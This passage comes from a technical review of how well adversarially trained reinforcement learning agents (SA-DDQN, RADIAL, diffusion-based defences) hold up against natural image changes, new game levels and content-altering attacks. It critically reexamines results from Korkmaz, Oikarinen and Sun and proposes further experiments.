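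The settings differ from game to game, so Korkmaz presumably chose ones that did a lot of harm. That makes them slightly less natural than changes that occur by chance, although none of them depends on knowledge of the agent's network.

Korkmaz then applied the same settings to three kinds of agent in *BankHeist* and *Pong*. The vanilla agent uses Double DQN, a common refinement of DQN. SA-DDQN is the same algorithm with the penalty from Zhang and colleagues, and the third agent uses RADIAL. The table gives the impacts:

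| Change | *BankHeist*: SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Vanilla | *Pong*: SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
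| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Adversarial training did not make these agents robust to natural changes in general. Rotations of 1.4 and 3 degrees, and shifts of one or two pixels, reduced every agent to almost the lowest possible score.

### Are vanilla agents really more robust?

Korkmaz goes further and concludes that vanilla agents are more robust than adversarially trained ones, but the table does not show this. In 20 of its 24 comparisons between an adversarially trained agent and a vanilla one, the impacts differ by less than 0.04. In the other four, the adversarially trained agent was less affected. The largest difference was for blur in *BankHeist*, which barely reduced SA-DDQN's performance but eliminated almost all of the vanilla agent's.

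The table also leaves little room for adversarially trained agents to score worse than vanilla agents, though they could score better. Its settings came from the experiment on vanilla agents, where they had already pushed scores close to the minimum.

The claim therefore rests on a second set of experiments, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Across a wide range of strengths, the vanilla agents lost less performance than the adversarially trained ones. When β, the amount added to every pixel, was between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained agent failed almost completely while the vanilla agent was hardly affected.

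These tests are more informative because they include changes mild enough for some agents to cope with. They also show that the ranking of agents can depend on the size of the change. In *BankHeist*, with α = 1.2 and β = 40, SA-DDQN did slightly better than the vanilla agent, although both did badly.

The lower end of that brightness range is surprising, however. If β is in grey levels, adding 3.1 to each pixel takes an image only just outside a ball of radius 3/255. Oikarinen and colleagues ran PGD attacks of that radius on SA-DQN, and its score stayed at 21 in *Pong* and fell only from 1,238 to 1,213 in *BankHeist*. RADIAL lost almost nothing in either game. Both sets of results could be correct, because PGD can miss harmful images, the two studies trained separate agents, and they might have altered the images at different stages of processing. But uniform brightening is such a simple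 change that the discrepancy needs an explanation, and the best way to find one would be to repeat the experiment with several independently trained agents.

All three of these agents also belong to the DQN family, and other kinds of vanilla agents can behave differently. A3C, which trains an actor and a critic, kept its full score of 21 in *Pong* under attacks of up to 3/255 without any robust training. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the max-pooling in its network and partly to the randomness in its training.

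A limited search found no replication of or published reply to Korkmaz's comparison. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closest, remarking in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that changes of this kind can defeat the defence from Zhang and colleagues. Their remark agrees with the finding that adversarially trained agents are fragile, but it doesn't necessarily support the stronger claim that vanilla agents are less fragile.

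### The explanation from spatial frequencies

Korkmaz explains the results through spatial frequencies, which run from coarse patterns (low) to fine ones (high). A Fourier transform F separates them, and the energy at frequency f is

E(f) = Σ |F(u, v)|², summed over all u and v with max(u, v) = f.

The computed attack raised the energy at high frequencies, and compression lowered it. The changes to brightness, contrast and perspective lowered the energy at low frequencies. According to Korkmaz, training that concentrates on high-frequency disturbances makes an agent more vulnerable to disturbances at other frequencies.

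This may be part of the answer, but the epsilon-ball also contains low-frequency changes, including the lowest-frequency one, which is brightening the whole image by one grey level. RADIAL and SA-DQN with convex relaxation both train on bounds that hold for every image in the ball, including the brightened one. Their training leaves out large changes of any frequency.

The energy measure also can't explain the damage done by shifts. Shifting an image changes the phase of its Fourier components, but not their amplitude, so E(f) stays the same except for the effect of what enters and leaves at the border. Yet a shift of one or two pixels ruined all three agents in both games. Blur, which removes fine detail, had opposite effects on SA-DDQN and RADIAL in *BankHeist*, although both had been trained to resist small pixel changes.

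A direct test would train one agent to resist only high-frequency changes and another to resist only low-frequency ones, with the same limit on the size of the changes. If Korkmaz is right, each agent should do worse than a vanilla agent on the changes the other was trained to resist.

### New levels in three games

In another test without an attack, Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 200 levels of three games with randomly generated levels, then tested them on the full range of levels. As in the earlier *CoinRun* experiments, the layouts change too, so this isn't a pure test of visual shifts.

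| Game | Agent | Training levels | Full range of levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fruitbot* | PPO | 30.2 | 26.1 | 4.1 |
| | RADIAL | 28.0 | 26.1 | 2.0 |
| *CoinRun* | PPO | 8.3 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| | RADIAL | 7.1 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| *Jumper* | PPO | 8.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| | RADIAL | 6.6 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

On the full range of levels, RADIAL scores the same as PPO in two of the three games and slightly lower in the third. Its generalization gap is smaller than PPO's in all three games, but only because it did worse on the levels it had trained on. Kirk and colleagues warn against treating a smaller gap of this kind as better generalization.

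The protection against attacks did carry over to new levels. Under attacks of size 5/255 on the full range of levels, PPO's score in *Fruitbot* fell from 26.1 to 8.5, while RADIAL's fell only to 25.8. An agent can therefore learn to resist small pixel changes, even in unfamiliar scenes, without handling the scenes themselves any better.

### When the content of the image changes

Sun and colleagues tested defences against a harder change. Their attack, SHIFT, gives the agent a realistic image of a different situation. In a driving simulator, for example, it removes the pedestrians on a crossing from the image while they are still on the road.

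They tested SA-DQN and two later methods that also train a robust policy, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN. Two other defences, DP-DQN and DMBP, use a diffusion model to recover the true image before the agent acts. The table gives mean rewards over ten runs when the attack altered every frame. (*Doom* is a first-person shooting game.)

| Agent | *Freeway* | *BankHeist* | *Doom* | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
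| DQN, no attack | 34.1 | 680 | 75 | 40.3 |
| DQN | 1.2 | 0 | −354 | 9.8 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 3 | −375 | 5.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 6 | −300 | 5.2 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 12 | −335 | 0.9 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 15 | −116 | 18.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 20 | −185 | 20.8 |

None of the defences preserved normal performance. The three robust policies did much better than plain DQN in *Freeway*, but worse in the driving simulator. The two diffusion-based defences did best in all four columns, although in *BankHeist* that meant a score of 20 out of 680. The table gives a score without an attack only for plain DQN, so part of a defence's shortfall may come from playing worse even without an attack.

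However, this is a poor test of robustness to backgrounds. Removing the pedestrians can make a busy crossing look the same as an empty one, so no policy could brake at one and drive on at the other from that image alone. By contrast, a new wall behind the walker doesn't hide the walker's posture. SHIFT also uses the agent's own Q-values to decide what to change, so its changes aren't natural.

A smaller comparison in the same study is more relevant to natural changes. Sun and colleagues altered the images of a DP-DQN agent in *Freeway* in several simple ways and counted how often its action changed:

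| Change | Actions changed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack, ε = 1/255 | 3.5% | 30.0 |
| PGD attack, ε = 15/255 | 3.2% | 29.0 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 26.9% | 27.2 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 22.1% | 26.8 |

Rotating the image by one degree changed about eight times as many actions as an attack that could alter every pixel by 15 grey levels. The agent's reward was only slightly lower, so it evidently recovered from most of these changes. At least in this one game, a defence that removes pixel noise almost completely can leave the agent sensitive to tiny movements of the image.

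### Adversarial training or the remedies for distractors?

A limited search found no experiment that compares adversarially trained agents with the remedies for distractors on the same tests. The main results on adversarial training from images come from Atari games, where the agent chooses among a few discrete actions. Most results on augmentation, masks and the other remedies come from continuous control. The methods can still be compared, even though scores from the two settings can't.

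SVEA and SA-DQN both aim to make the critic respond to an altered image much as it does to the original, but they use different altered images. In the earlier overlay example, a black pixel rose to 0.4, a change of 102 grey levels, or 102 times the radius of the usual ball. SVEA samples a few such images and guarantees nothing about the rest, whereas SA-DQN can give a guarantee for every image in a tiny region around the original. A new background is far outside that region but may be close to some of the overlays, which is consistent with SVEA's gains on recoloured scenes and videos.

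Even weak augmentation is a more natural choice than adversarial training for handling small movements of the picture. DrQ trains on random shifts of up to four pixels, which include the one- and two-pixel shifts that ruined the performance of all of Korkmaz's agents. This training should help against those shifts, but an Atari experiment would have to confirm it. Results from KAGE-Bench also suggest that agents trained with shifts may fail to learn some games at all.

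Augmentation may not protect an agent against computed attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested a vanilla PPO agent on Hopper, a one-legged robot, using positions and velocities instead of images. Random noise lowered its reward from 3,168 to 2,915, while their strongest attack of the same size lowered it to 734. Augmentation also makes random changes, so an agent may handle nearly all of them and still fail on the rare image an attacker would choose. An agent that faces both new surroundings and deliberate attacks might need both augmentation and adversarial training, but whether they work well together is an open question.

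KAGE-Bench would be a good place to compare adversarially trained agents with agents trained in other ways. RADIAL already has an image-based PPO version, and Cherepanov and colleagues have published results for plain PPO and for PPO with colour cutout. Training RADIAL on the same pairs would show whether resistance to small pixel changes helps, hurts or makes no difference when a black background turns purple. Running PGD attacks on the agents trained with colour cutout would test whether that training also protects against adversarial changes. Such a study should vary the strength of each change from barely visible to severe, so that no agent scores at the minimum from the start.
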